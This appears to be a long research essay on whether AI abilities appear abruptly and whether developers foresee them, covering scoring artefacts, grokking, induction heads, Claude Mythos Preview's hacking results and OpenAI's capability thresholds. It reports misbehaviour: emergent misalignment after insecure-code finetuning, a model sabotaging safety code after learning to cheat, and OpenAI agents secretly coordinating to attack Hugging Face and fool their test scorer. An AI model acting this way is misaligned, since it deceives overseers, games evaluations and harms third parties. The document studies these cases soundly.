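A year later, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo) argued that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. A model produces its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If the chance of getting each token right is *p*, and the answer counts only when all *n* tokens are right, the chance of a correct answer is roughly *p* to the power *n*. This treats the tokens as independent, which Schaeffer and his colleagues admit is false but close enough to reproduce the published curves. *p* can improve steadily with scale while *p* to the power *n* stays near zero for a long time.

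Here are the figures for an answer of ten tokens, with five imaginary models in order of size.

| Chance that each token is right | Loss per token | Tokens right out of ten, on average | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 70% | 0.36 | 7 | 2.8% |
| 80% | 0.22 | 8 | 10.7% |
| 90% | 0.11 | 9 | 34.9% |
| 95% | 0.05 | 9.5 | 59.9% |

On a test with 100 questions, the first model would score zero about nine times in ten. A researcher would record that it cannot do the task, although it gets half the tokens right. On 10,000 questions it would solve about ten, a small score that the next model improves on.

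Schaeffer's team tested both effects on four models in the GPT-3 family, from 350 million to 175 billion weights, by having them multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. When only fully correct answers counted, the models showed the familiar jump on answers of four or five digits. The researchers then rescored the same answers by how many tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to correct each one, and the jump became a steady improvement. They also generated more test questions and found that even the smallest model gave fully correct answers more often than chance.

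They could not run most of the other models with claimed jumps, because the developers kept them private, so they looked at published results on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Hand-labelled examples of emergence appeared under only four of the 39 scoring methods. Two of these, exact match and multiple-choice grade, accounted for over 92% of the examples. Exact match is the all-or-nothing rule above, and multiple-choice grade gives a point when the model puts its highest probability on the correct option.

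The multiple-choice grade creates a jump in a different way. Suppose there are two options and three successively larger models give the correct one a probability of 30%, 45% and 55%. Their grades are 0, 0 and 1, because only the third model gives the correct option the higher probability. The Brier score, which for two options is the squared distance between the correct option's probability and 100%, falls from 0.49 to 0.30 to 0.20. When Schaeffer's team switched from the grade to the Brier score for Google's LaMDA models, the jumps they examined disappeared.

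The researchers even produced jumps on purpose in image networks, where nobody had reported any. They trained one kind of network to compress pictures and restore them, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks got larger. They then counted only the pictures restored to within a fixed error, and with a suitable cutoff, the ability seemed to appear suddenly.

### What survives a change of score

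Schaeffer's team made a weaker claim than their paper's title suggests. They wrote that language models may well have emergent abilities and that only some of the reported ones look like mirages. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) supports that caution. The team scored models on MMLU and a test of common sense by the probability they gave to the correct answer, a continuous measure, and still saw a jump on both.

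A real jump could happen if a network learns many small skills one by one and a task needs several of them together, a possibility Schaeffer's team discussed with interest. A model with four of the five necessary skills would then do little better than one with none, and the probability it gives the correct answer might hardly change until it learned the fifth.

Another objection is practical and does not dispute the arithmetic. People often need the whole answer to be correct. A ten-digit account number with nine correct digits is useless, and a program that is 95% right may not run. If a model's success rate at such a task rises from 0.1% to 60%, the change is important to anyone who uses it, however smoothly the chance of getting each token right rose.

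The smooth quantity is useful to builders if they measure it. Someone who had tracked the second column of the table, and knew that answers had ten tokens, could have predicted the last column well in advance. But they would have needed a reason to test models on addition while the models were still failing at it. Wei's team had made such a measurement for six BIG-Bench tasks. The loss on the correct answers improved among small models whose scores were flat, but the team could not use it to predict the model size at which scores would start to rise.

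### Looking for very rare successes

In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) kept the all-or-nothing score but measured it far more finely. Their method, PassUntil, has a model attempt the same problem repeatedly until it succeeds once or twice, then divides the number of successes by the number of attempts. The researchers usually capped attempts at 100,000. A model that first succeeds on its 40,000th attempt gets a score of 0.0025%, whereas an ordinary test would give it zero.

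With these tiny scores, they found a scaling law for tasks that has the same form as the formula the Apple team later fitted to benchmark scores, but uses the number of weights instead of computation. If *P* is the success rate, −log *P* shrinks by the same proportion each time the number of weights doubles. They trained models with 30 million to 1.5 billion weights, fitted the law to each problem separately, and predicted the success rate of a model with 2.4 billion weights.

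| Test | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Programming (HumanEval), first series of models | 5.987% | 5.990% |
| Programming (HumanEval), second series | 4.402% | 4.279% |
| Reasoning about dates | 0.352% | 0.346% |
| Naming a film from emoji | 0.311% | 0.261% |

The paper's summary reports the first row, where the error is 0.05%. The last row, the task that other researchers had cited as emergent, is off by 19%. Even so, predicting a success rate of a quarter of one percent that closely is an achievement, since most tests would not have detected the ability. However, the extrapolation was short, because the largest model was only 1.6 times the size of the next largest and used about 2.5 times the computation.

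The law failed on some tasks. Hu's team tried eight puzzles in which the model has to pick up an unusual pattern from a few examples. On five, success grew increasingly faster than the law predicted, which the team called accelerated emergence. On the other three, the smallest models failed all 100,000 attempts, leaving gaps in the curve even with this method. The team could fit a curve to the accelerating tasks afterwards but did not claim it could predict them.

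People had often attributed such acceleration to tasks having many steps. Hu and colleagues proved that this explanation fails if each step follows the law, because the hardest step eventually limits performance on the whole task and growth slows. They proposed instead that a network can contain several circuits (groups of components that together do a particular job) for the same task, and that the best circuit determines the result.

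Suppose, with invented numbers, that −log *P* for one circuit starts at 8 and falls by a fifth each time the network doubles in size, while for another it starts at 20 and halves. In the two smallest networks the first circuit is better, with success rates of 0.03% and 0.17%. A developer who extended that trend would predict 3.8% for a network 16 times the size of the smallest. But the second circuit takes over at the second doubling, and the actual rate is 29%. The prediction fails even though the measurements were accurate and the law was correct, because the second circuit could not be detected in the small networks' results. If the hypothesis is right, a good fit to the early data can never rule out a surprise, though Hu's team called their own test of it superficial.

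### Finetuning and loss thresholds

Some small models fail a task however many times they try it. Others are tested on multiple-choice questions, where lucky guesses hide any small improvement. Snell and colleagues used another method to get information from such models, finetuning, which is further training on examples of the task. The jump in performance then appeared in weaker models, and finetuning on more examples made it appear in even weaker ones.

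They plotted scores against the training loss and not against size, because models of different sizes with the same loss tend to perform about equally well. On such a plot the jump becomes a loss threshold:

score = *B* + *A* · max(*E* − *L*, 0)

Here *L* is the model's loss, *E* is the threshold, *B* is the score from guessing and *A* is how fast the score rises once the loss falls below the threshold. Suppose that *E* is 2.0, *B* is 25% and *A* is 50 points per unit of loss. Models with losses of 2.3 and 2.1 both score 25%, one with 1.9 scores 30%, and one with 1.7 scores 40%. The first two models look equally incapable from their scores, although the first is three times as far from the threshold as the second.

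The prediction works in three steps:

1. Finetune saved versions of a small model from different points in its training, using different numbers of examples, and find the threshold for each number.
2. Fit a curve to show how the threshold moves as the number of examples shrinks.
3. Extend the curve to the handful of examples that fit in an ordinary prompt. The result is the loss at which an unmodified model should begin to succeed.

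Snell's team tried this on four standard tests, and each time the predicted threshold was within 0.1 of the true one. At best, they could predict the jump using models trained with a quarter of the computation it required. This would give a developer whose computation grew fourfold every year about a year's notice.

An error of 0.1 can still matter, because in the made-up scaling law from the previous section, going from 2.0 to 1.9 takes almost seven times as much computation. The team also chose tests on which larger models had already improved abruptly, so it knew there was a threshold to find. For a task that no model can do, the same procedure would predict a threshold whether or not the ability was going to appear there.

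Finetuning suits an ability that a developer has already identified and fears, because someone can write a few hundred examples of it. Builders could use finetuning to estimate the threshold for a certain kind of laboratory planning, for example. Examples of AGI are harder to specify, unless the builders first break it down into tasks and choose the right ones.

### Abrupt changes within a training run

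The jumps described so far occur between one model and a larger one, which may be years apart. A single network can also change abruptly during training. Krakauer and colleagues would reserve the word "emergence" for cases in which a network forms a new and more economical internal organisation. The two best-known abrupt changes during training come closer to meeting that definition than jumps in test scores do.

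The first is the formation of induction heads. An attention head is a component that lets a language model use earlier parts of the text. An induction head continues patterns that have already occurred in the text. If a story mentions a character called Tavik Orlen, and the name Tavik comes up again a page later, the head makes "Orlen" more likely as the next word, even though the name never appeared in training. The induction head relies on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which marks each word with the word before it. The induction head can then find the word marked "Tavik" and copy it.

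A network with one layer cannot do this, and in deeper networks the ability arrives suddenly. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026), a single-author preprint, examined saved versions of public models. One test measured how much better a model predicts a random sequence when it repeats. In the Pythia models, after about 1.1 billion tokens of training, repetition lowered the loss by only 0.02. By the next saved version, at about 2.1 billion tokens, it lowered the loss by 9.7, which means the model gave the right token about 16,000 times as much probability. The previous-token head's score rose first. At 1.1 billion tokens it was already about ten times its starting level, while the induction head's score was still close to zero.

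Howe found the same order in two generations of models from the Allen Institute for AI. In the newer generation, the precursor was present after a billion tokens, before the ability had appeared. The ability was present at 21 billion tokens, but the gap between saved versions makes the exact lead uncertain.

The second change is grokking, which Alethea Power and colleagues described in 2022. They trained small networks on problems such as addition with a fixed modulus. With a modulus of 97, 60 plus 50 is 13, because 97 is subtracted from any total of 97 or more. A network sees some of the possible problems in training and soon gets all of them right, but fails on the rest because it has only memorised the answers. Long after its training score has reached 100%, it starts to solve problems it has never seen, and before long it gets nearly all of them right.

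According to an explanation that Hu and colleagues adopt from other researchers, the network contains one circuit that memorises the training examples and another that applies the general rule, and grokking happens when training makes the second more efficient than the first. The second circuit develops during the long period when the test score stays flat. Researchers who know what this circuit looks like can measure its growth inside the network, but a developer who sees only the training and test scores would conclude that the network had just memorised the examples.

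These internal signs are easy to misread. Howe analysed 466 grokking runs, some on modular arithmetic and some on recognising handwritten digits. On the digits, a forecast that combined several internal measurements gave a median warning of 10,400 training steps, about 60% of the delay before the jump. The size of the network's weights also predicted the jump in ordinary runs. But when the training was changed to keep the weights at a size where ordinary runs never grok, the networks grokked anyway. Weight size then gave no warning, and the combined forecast, which relied on it, failed too. A simpler measure of what the network had come to represent still worked, but was more prone to false alarms.

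On modular arithmetic, no method could keep false alarms to 5%. Some runs that had learned the wrong structure and would never grok showed stronger signs of progress than the successful runs did just before grokking.

### Forecasting the moment of a jump

Howe then tried to forecast when induction heads would form. He trained 30 small two-layer language models that differed only in their random starting point, and the ability appeared between step 5,650 and step 7,400. Networks can be extremely sensitive to how they begin. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (Havlík, 2025) quotes a study in which changing one initial weight by a ten-billionth had as much effect as redrawing all of them.

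He also trained 15 models that could never acquire the ability. Ten learned from text without repetitions, so they had nothing to copy, and five had only one layer. These runs make it possible to measure a false-alarm rate, which forecasts of AI abilities usually lack.

The simplest rule raised an alarm when the previous-token head's score passed 0.10. Howe compared it with a rule based on the training loss, for which he picked the best threshold in hindsight.

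| Rule | Rank correlation with the time of the jump | Median lead |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token head passes 0.10 | 0.977 | 975 steps |
| Training loss passes 2.077 | 0.977 | 50 steps |

A rank correlation (ρ) of 1 again means a perfect ranking, so both rules put the runs in almost exactly the right order. But the loss rule triggered as the jump took place, and in at least one run it was 25 steps late, while the internal rule triggered ahead of the jump by about 15% of the training time. Howe had planned to judge the rules by correlation alone, which would have made them look equally good.

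The rule raised no false alarms on the ten runs without repetitions. Howe suspected that this test was too easy, because in his artificial language a previous-token head was useful only if there was something to copy. He therefore designed a second language in which knowing the previous token helps to predict the next one even when there is nothing to copy, and trained ten more blocked models on it. The simple rule gave a false alarm on all ten. A combined rule, which Howe had fixed before the test, also required the model to show slight copying behaviour at the same moment. It gave no false alarms, and it ranked ten successful runs in perfect order, with a median lead of 1,900 steps.

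The fixed lead did not hold under every change either. Halving the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, made the gap between alarm and jump 2.3 times as long. Howe looked back over 80 runs and noticed that the alarm nearly always came at about 84% of the time to the jump. After an alarm at step 5,000, he would therefore expect the jump near step 5,950, with a forecast range of 5,550 to 6,800. He wrote down the rule for calculating this range, then tried it on five new runs with a learning rate he had not used before. All five jumps fell within the forecast range. Nobody knows why the figure should be 84%, or whether it holds for other abilities.

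The combined rule gave no false alarms in all 33 blocked runs. That is encouraging, but with so few runs the true false-alarm rate could still be nearly 9%, which would make most alarms false if the event were rare. Howe also used tiny models, which he trained on artificial languages with one consumer graphics card. He registered his predictions in his own public files rather than with an outside body.

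The bigger obstacle is that the method works only for an ability that researchers have already named and whose precursor they know. A company that trains one enormous model also lacks 30 similar models on which to calibrate the forecast, and blocked models to show how often the forecast is wrong. Howe suggests that companies could train their own blocked models by leaving out the data an ability needs. They would still have to know what to look for. Researchers learned that the previous-token head comes before the induction head by studying models that had both, but nobody can yet study an AGI model to find its precursors.

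## Abilities that developers found after training

Builders sometimes learn what a system can do only after they have finished it. In an early case, around 2000, Jon Bird and Paul Layzell of the University of Sussex used simulated natural selection to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady repeating signal. According to How We Get To Next's *Superintelligence Now!*, their software tried random connections between transistors, kept the arrangements whose output came closest to a regular pulse, and then varied those. After many generations the circuit gave a reliable signal, but Bird and Layzell could find nothing in it that oscillated.

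The signal came from other computers in the room, whose internal clocks give off faint radio waves. The software had built a radio receiver. Nobody had given the circuit an antenna, but the metal tracks on the circuit board picked up the waves and the transistors amplified them.

Bird and Layzell had planned the output, but they had not planned or predicted how the circuit produced it, and they could not explain it until they inspected the circuit. If they had checked only the signal, they might have believed they had an oscillator until somebody switched it on in a room without computers. Benchmarks have a similar weakness, because a score counts right answers and the builders have to find out separately what produced them.

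### Learning from examples in the prompt

In February 2019 OpenAI published GPT-2, a language model trained on about 40 gigabytes of text from web pages. The developers had filtered out non-English pages, and a later check found only about 10 megabytes of French in the data. Yet when they gave the model some French sentences with their English translations, followed by a new French sentence, it translated the new sentence into English. The translations were poor but better than those of some systems built for translation, and the developers wrote that this surprised them.

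Given "France, Paris; Japan, Tokyo; Kenya", a model will probably continue with "Nairobi", although nobody has asked it for a capital city. Researchers call this in-context learning, and few-shot prompting relies on it.

OpenAI had seen a weak form of in-context learning in GPT-2, fifteen months before GPT-3, and expected it to improve with size. It made GPT-3 more than a hundred times as large as GPT-2, partly to test that idea. On a test of predicting the last word of a short passage, GPT-3 got 76% right with no examples and 86% with several. GPT-3's in-context learning was only partly a surprise, though people often describe it as a complete one. OpenAI had correctly predicted the improvement, but nobody had written the ability into the training objective or could explain it at the time. Researchers explained part of it two years later, when they described induction heads.

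Krakauer and colleagues mention an argument that many other abilities people call emergent come from in-context learning combined with training to follow instructions. Larger models get predictably better at using the examples in a prompt, which improves their scores on many tests. If the argument is right, a builder who had measured in-context learning in models of several sizes could have anticipated many of these abilities at once.

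### Step-by-step prompting

GPT-3 was bad at multi-step arithmetic problems. In the summer of 2020, hobbyists playing AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on GPT-3, noticed that the model did better if they got a character in the story to explain the steps. Jason Wei and others at Google published the idea as chain-of-thought prompting, in which each example in the prompt includes written steps, in January 2022, twenty months after OpenAI described GPT-3. The method raised the score of Google's PaLM on a test of school mathematics from 18% to 57%.

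That May, Takeshi Kojima of the University of Tokyo and his colleagues found that they could leave out the examples and add "Let's think step by step" to the prompt instead. This raised the accuracy of a version of GPT-3 on easy arithmetic word problems from 18% to 79%. When they added "Abrakadabra!" instead, accuracy was about 16%.

This is partly because a language model does a limited amount of computation for each token it writes. Suppose a shop buys 23 boxes of 17 pens and sends back 40 pens. A model that has to answer immediately must multiply and subtract before it writes its first digit. If it first writes that 23 times 17 is 391, it can use that number and only has to subtract 40.

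The ability was unplanned, and as far as the published record shows, nobody predicted it. OpenAI's staff may have noticed it earlier and said nothing. The version of GPT-3 that Kojima's team used had been further trained to follow instructions, so some of the improvement may not have been available in 2020, though the hobbyists' results show that at least part of it was.

Wei's team found that writing out intermediate steps brought little or no benefit in models with fewer than about 100 billion weights, which produced fluent but illogical steps. A company that tested the method on small models first would probably have dropped it before trying it on a large one.

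A test of a finished model shows only the minimum it can do. Gwern Branwen concluded from his experiments with GPT-3 in 2020 that a good answer proves the model can do something, but a bad answer may only mean that the prompt was bad. Once developers knew that models did better when they wrote out their working, they began to plan for it. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, learned through reinforcement learning to work through problems at length in writing before it answered.

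### Claude Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview's skill at computer security, which Anthropic had not trained for, is a more recent case. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) confirmed in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that the skill came with general improvements. Anthropic had earlier asked its previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, to write exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to take control of software, for a set of flaws in the part of the Firefox browser that runs JavaScript. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times when Anthropic repeated the experiment. Anthropic also ran both models on about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs and counted how often each model took complete control of the program.

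Since Anthropic sells these models, an outside measurement is useful. The British government's AI Security Institute provides one in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The institute built a simulated company network that an attacker needs 32 steps to take over, and estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours.

| Test | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
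| Working Firefox exploits | 2 | 181 |
| Complete control of open-source programs | 0 | 10 |
| Average steps completed in the simulated network, out of 32 | 16 | 22 |
| Attempts that conquered the whole network, out of 10 | 0 | 3 |

These were easier targets than a well-run company. The Firefox experiment left out some of the browser's defences, and the simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. But the institute found that the model was still making progress when it reached the spending limit for each attempt. A month later, a newer version completed the network in 6 of 10 attempts and also completed a second network, which no earlier model had done (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

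Anthropic appears to have foreseen that its models would get better at exploiting flaws. In March 2026 it wrote that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding flaws than at exploiting them, but that this gap was unlikely to last very long. About a month later it announced Mythos Preview, which closed the gap. However, Anthropic had been using an early version of that model internally since 24 February, so it may already have seen the gap close when it made the prediction, and outsiders cannot tell whether it had.

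The jump was large, though not wildly off the trend. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen security benchmarks, most of which test exploit writing, and found that Mythos Preview's ability in April 2026 was seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. Opus 4.6's two successes were also a faint early sign, of the kind Hu and colleagues looked for by letting models try the same problem thousands of times.

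Mythos Preview's skill was therefore unplanned, but only its size and timing were unpredicted. Nobody has traced how the network produces it. Anthropic noticed the skill soon after it appeared. Carlini and his colleagues described about a month of testing before the 7 April announcement, so they probably began within two weeks of the model's first internal use. They already had the tests because Anthropic was tracking this ability in every model.

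The evidence is less clear on finding flaws than on exploiting them. The number of serious flaws recorded by 21 large organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had launched a project to search important software for flaws, with up to $100 million in free use of its models. Epoch AI notes that older models might have found many of the same flaws if somebody had paid for as much searching. AISLE, a startup, claims that some small, freely available models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. In curl, a code library whose maintainers had already checked it with several AI tools, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and made four mistaken reports.

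Recognising a flaw is easier than finding it, so AISLE's result is not conclusive. But if the spending explains most of the increase, models that anyone could use already had much of this ability, which had gone largely unused because a thorough search was expensive.

### Broad effects of narrow training

Finetuning can also change a finished model in ways that nobody intended. In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues described an effect they called emergent misalignment. They finetuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers a programming request with insecure code and does not mention the security flaw. They then asked the model a selected set of questions about other subjects. In about 20% of its answers, it gave malicious advice, praised tyrants or wrote that AI should enslave humanity. The original GPT-4o never did this on the same questions.

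The effect disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, although the model was learning to write the same code. The code alone was therefore not the cause. Apparently it mattered whether the examples showed an assistant deceiving someone.

Before publishing, Betley's team tested whether other researchers could have predicted its results. The team gave researchers a long list of possible experimental results, some real and some invented, and asked how surprising each would be. The respondents rated the real results as highly surprising. The survey is better evidence than the usual claim that everyone was astonished, because the respondents did not know which results were real. However, the team did not ask for probabilities, and the respondents were not the people who had built GPT-4o.

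Later experiments made the effect look more general. In 2025 Edward Turner and colleagues produced it by training models on bad medical advice, including one model with only half a billion weights. That November, Anthropic researchers reported that a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks also tried to sabotage code for safety research in about 12% of trials. At OpenAI, researchers found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that corresponded to a malicious character and grew stronger during finetuning. In at least one experiment, the pattern grew stronger while the model's answers still looked normal.

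Betley's result concerns a model's dispositions, or what it tends to do, rather than its abilities. GPT-4o could already write malicious advice, and the finetuning made it do so unprompted. Still, the effect was unplanned and unpredicted, and researchers can only partly explain it. Nobody reported it until GPT-4o had been public for nine months. To understand what they have made, builders also need to know a model's dispositions, because these affect which abilities it will use and which it will show in a test.

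### Agents that were meant to be isolated

In July 2026 OpenAI tested the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents, which are language models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them had set up and used a message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. Around 700 went on to join an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They seem to have attacked it mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Many of them had mistakenly been given impossible tasks.

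The first message on the board dates from 8 July, and Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company discovered on 20 July, twelve days after the first message, that its agents were probably responsible. The company had access to the agents' records throughout that time.

OpenAI arguably already knew about the ability and failed to foresee only how agents would use it. Developers train agents to write code, read messages and divide up work, and any one of these agents could have done all three on request. OpenAI had not expected so many of them to do so together without being asked.

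According to METR, the agents reached milestones that none of them could have reached alone, often because some ran experiments that helped the others but put their own tasks at risk. So the group had abilities that even a thorough test of a single agent could not have measured.

It is hard to say how far OpenAI could have predicted the episode. METR mentions earlier incidents during training that may have been precursors, but it did not investigate them. The explanation is also incomplete. The investigators had the written reasoning of about 1,300 agents, which was far too much to read, so they relied heavily on other AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

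### What surprise proves

Krakauer and colleagues object to treating surprises like these as evidence of emergence, because surprise depends on what the observer expected, and an observer may not know what was in the training data. They argue that researchers should call an untrained ability emergent only after showing that it is new and general, does not rest on memorised text, is absent from simpler models, and was unexpected given the model's size and data. In their view, nobody has conclusively shown this for any of the claimed cases.

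The claim that an ability emerged is weaker the more of that ability was already in the training text. GPT-2's developers were surprised that it could translate because they thought they had removed the French from its training text, but 10 megabytes of it were still there. Krakauer and his colleagues suggest that human language may contain so much information about the world that training a model on enough of it amounts to programming the model.

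Mythos Preview passes some of these tests and fails others. When Carlini and colleagues asked the model to exploit known flaws in Linux, it sometimes referred to published instructions, so memorisation was a real worry. They therefore had it look for unreported flaws, which it could not have memorised. One of the flaws it found, in the operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old. But the techniques it combined were well known, and Carlini and colleagues write that nobody should be surprised that language models are improving at this work. Opus 4.6, a simpler model, also had some of this ability, as its two exploits show.

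Krakauer and his colleagues would be more impressed by evidence from inside the network. Researchers trained a model only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello and found that it had formed an internal representation of the board, which no one had shown it. Such a representation compactly summarises many lists of moves. Even this example is disputed, because another study concluded that the supposed representation was closer to a large collection of rules of thumb.

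Developers can fail to foresee an ability whether or not it counts as "emergent", though the objection to that word is a good one. A model that can break into a bank because it has memorised ten thousand security manuals is as dangerous as one that has worked out the principles itself. If abilities come largely from the training text, developers could be surprised less often by searching that text in advance, as OpenAI could have searched for French. But with trillions of words, they would have to know what to search for, and Howe's internal measurements have the same difficulty.

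### Incomplete lists

None of these systems turned out to be AGI. In each case the builders had missed one ability, one way of using a model or one tendency, and were roughly right about the rest of the system. AGI could go unnoticed in a finished model only if a single change in how people used it removed many separate weaknesses at once. Step-by-step prompting comes closest to a precedent, since it improved arithmetic, common-sense reasoning and puzzles with symbols together. But PaLM still scored only 57% on school mathematics with it, which is far from doing the full range of human intellectual work.

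The cases are more worrying for what builders choose to test. Anthropic planned to test for hacking, and it measured Mythos Preview's skill within weeks. Nobody seems to have planned to test for step-by-step working in 2020, and it took twenty months to reach the research literature. The broad effects of training on insecure code took nine months. If builders did not test for an ability that turned out to be the last one an AGI needed, they could have an AGI before they knew it.

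These cases are too few and too selective a sample to show how often developers discover abilities after training. Nobody can count the abilities that remain undiscovered in existing models.

The number of people who use a model probably also matters. The first people known to have found step-by-step prompting were members of the public playing a game, and outside researchers discovered what training on insecure code does to GPT-4o. A company that keeps its best model to itself loses this help, because far fewer people can try unusual things with it.

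## Warnings and measurements by the developers themselves

AI companies have named in advance some of the abilities that worry them, so one can check whether they saw those abilities coming. A capability threshold is a level of ability, in dangerous tasks or in automating research, at which a developer has promised extra measures. OpenAI sets its thresholds in its Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023. It has promised to release a model at the High level only with strong safeguards against misuse, and to halt development of a model at the Critical level until stronger safeguards exist.

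### How much notice OpenAI gave

OpenAI rates a model High in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice with basic training to create a biological or chemical threat. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), published on 25 February, reported that several tests put its models "on the cusp" of this level and that OpenAI expected models to cross it in the near future. On 18 June, OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) repeated the warning for "upcoming" models. On 17 July, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can operate a browser and a computer on its own, and treated it as High.

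In computer security, High means that a model can write working exploits for unknown flaws in well-defended systems, or can give real help with complex, stealthy intrusions. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max System Card* (2025) warned of this level on 19 November 2025, in almost the same words as the first biology warning. Three weeks later, OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) said the company was planning as though each new model could be High. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High on 5 February 2026.

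| Threshold | Date of notice | What OpenAI said | Crossing | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, High | 25 February 2025 | Models will cross in the near future | 17 July 2025 (ChatGPT agent) | 142 days |
| Biology, High | 18 June 2025 | Upcoming models will cross | 17 July 2025 (ChatGPT agent) | 29 days |
| Computer security, High | 19 November 2025 | Models will cross in the near future | 5 February 2026 (GPT-5.3-Codex) | 78 days |
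| Computer security, High | 10 December 2025 | Each new model could cross | 5 February 2026 (GPT-5.3-Codex) | 57 days |
| Computer security, Critical | 7 August 2026 | Astra may already have crossed | 1 September 2026 (GPT-6 Astra) | 25 days |

OpenAI warned the public before both High crossings, but the warnings were short. The longest was 142 days, about a fifth of the two years in the company's charter.

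The earlier notice in each pair is the better evidence of foresight. OpenAI runs its safety tests during training, so by 18 June it may already have had results from the model it released on 17 July. In February it was looking further ahead, since deep research ran on an early version of the o3 model, and o3 itself was still below High in June. The November notice also came before a model that OpenAI judged to be below High, GPT-5.2-Codex, and OpenAI repeated the same warning.

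The 25 days in the last row of the table are the time OpenAI took to confirm a suspicion about a model it already had, rather than the lead time of a prediction. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) states that the company tested Astra over the previous few days and concluded "last night" that it could not rule out Critical. The post cites the biology warning of June 2025 as a precedent but mentions no such warning for Critical. This is the clearest case of a crossing without advance notice, though OpenAI's staff may have expected it privately.

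Anthropic's warning is harder to date. When it released Claude 4 in May 2025, it took new precautions, which it calls ASL-3, because the model might help people make biological or nuclear weapons, according to Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025). It appears to have warned in February, when it released its previous model, that the next one might well need these precautions, which would be about three months' notice.

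### What a precautionary label proves

A label of High does not show that the model has the ability. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent system card* states that the company had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm, and that it applied the label as a precaution. Fortune (2025) reported that Keren Gu, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said the same. OpenAI also labeled GPT-5 High a few weeks later, for the same reason.

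Public statements could make the evidence sound firmer than it was. According to Fortune (2026), Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called GPT-5.3-Codex the company's first model that "hits" the High threshold in computer security. But OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) claims only that the company could not rule out the model having reached that threshold.

These labels also make the forecasts easier to fulfil. A company that expects to cross a threshold soon will be quicker to say that it cannot rule out a crossing, so its forecast and the event that confirms it are not independent. If GPT-5.3-Codex was below High, the true crossing came later, and the true lead was longer than 78 days by an unknown amount. The label still helps safety by bringing in safeguards early, but it is poor evidence of how well OpenAI can predict an ability.

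On exercises in which a model has to break into a computer system to find a hidden string of text, OpenAI's best score rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November. That is a strong sign of progress, but no particular score corresponds to the High threshold, because the exercises use deliberately weak systems and the threshold concerns well-defended ones.

The evidence for Critical was much better. A model is Critical if it can, without human intervention, find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on a public test of exploit writing. The company worried that the model had seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed, serious flaws in the part of the Chrome browser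 that runs JavaScript. Astra did far better on this test than the previous model and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led tests, it also broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system. As late as 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) had called the company's evidence preliminary.

OpenAI forecast two of the three threshold crossings, and it had weak evidence for both. It did not publicly forecast the third, which it could demonstrate. Three crossings at one company are too few to establish a pattern. It may simply be easier to announce in advance that a model will be given a label than that it will have an ability.

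OpenAI had known since 2023 which abilities to test for, but it had no threshold for what happened in July 2026, when hundreds of its agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face. Astra was not involved, and OpenAI had rated every model before it below Critical.

### Rules that assume advance sight

A company can detect that it is nearing a threshold before crossing it if it tests often enough and sets its warning level low enough. Anthropic's first safety policy, of September 2023, took this approach. It called for tests at every fourfold increase in effective computation, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra computing power, and set the warning level about sixfold below the dangerous level.

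The margin between the warning line and the dangerous level has to be larger than the interval between tests. In an invented example, the warning line is at 20 units of computation and the dangerous level is at 120. In the worst case, the company tests a model at 19 units, just below the line, and sees nothing. If it tests again when computation has grown fourfold, the next test comes at 76 units, past the line but still well short of 120. With a tenfold interval, the next test would come at 190 units, past the dangerous level.

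This works only if ability grows with effective computation in a way the company can estimate. If the ability appears abruptly, the model at 76 units may still fail every test. Improvements in post-training are also hard to convert into units of computation, so Google DeepMind's framework of May 2024 scheduled tests both for every sixfold increase in effective computation and for every three months of finetuning progress. Both companies have since revised their policies.

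Another reason for a margin is that a test shows only the minimum a model can do, as OpenAI acknowledged about its deep research results. OpenAI's safety advisers therefore review results that seem to be approaching a warning level, without waiting for them to cross it.

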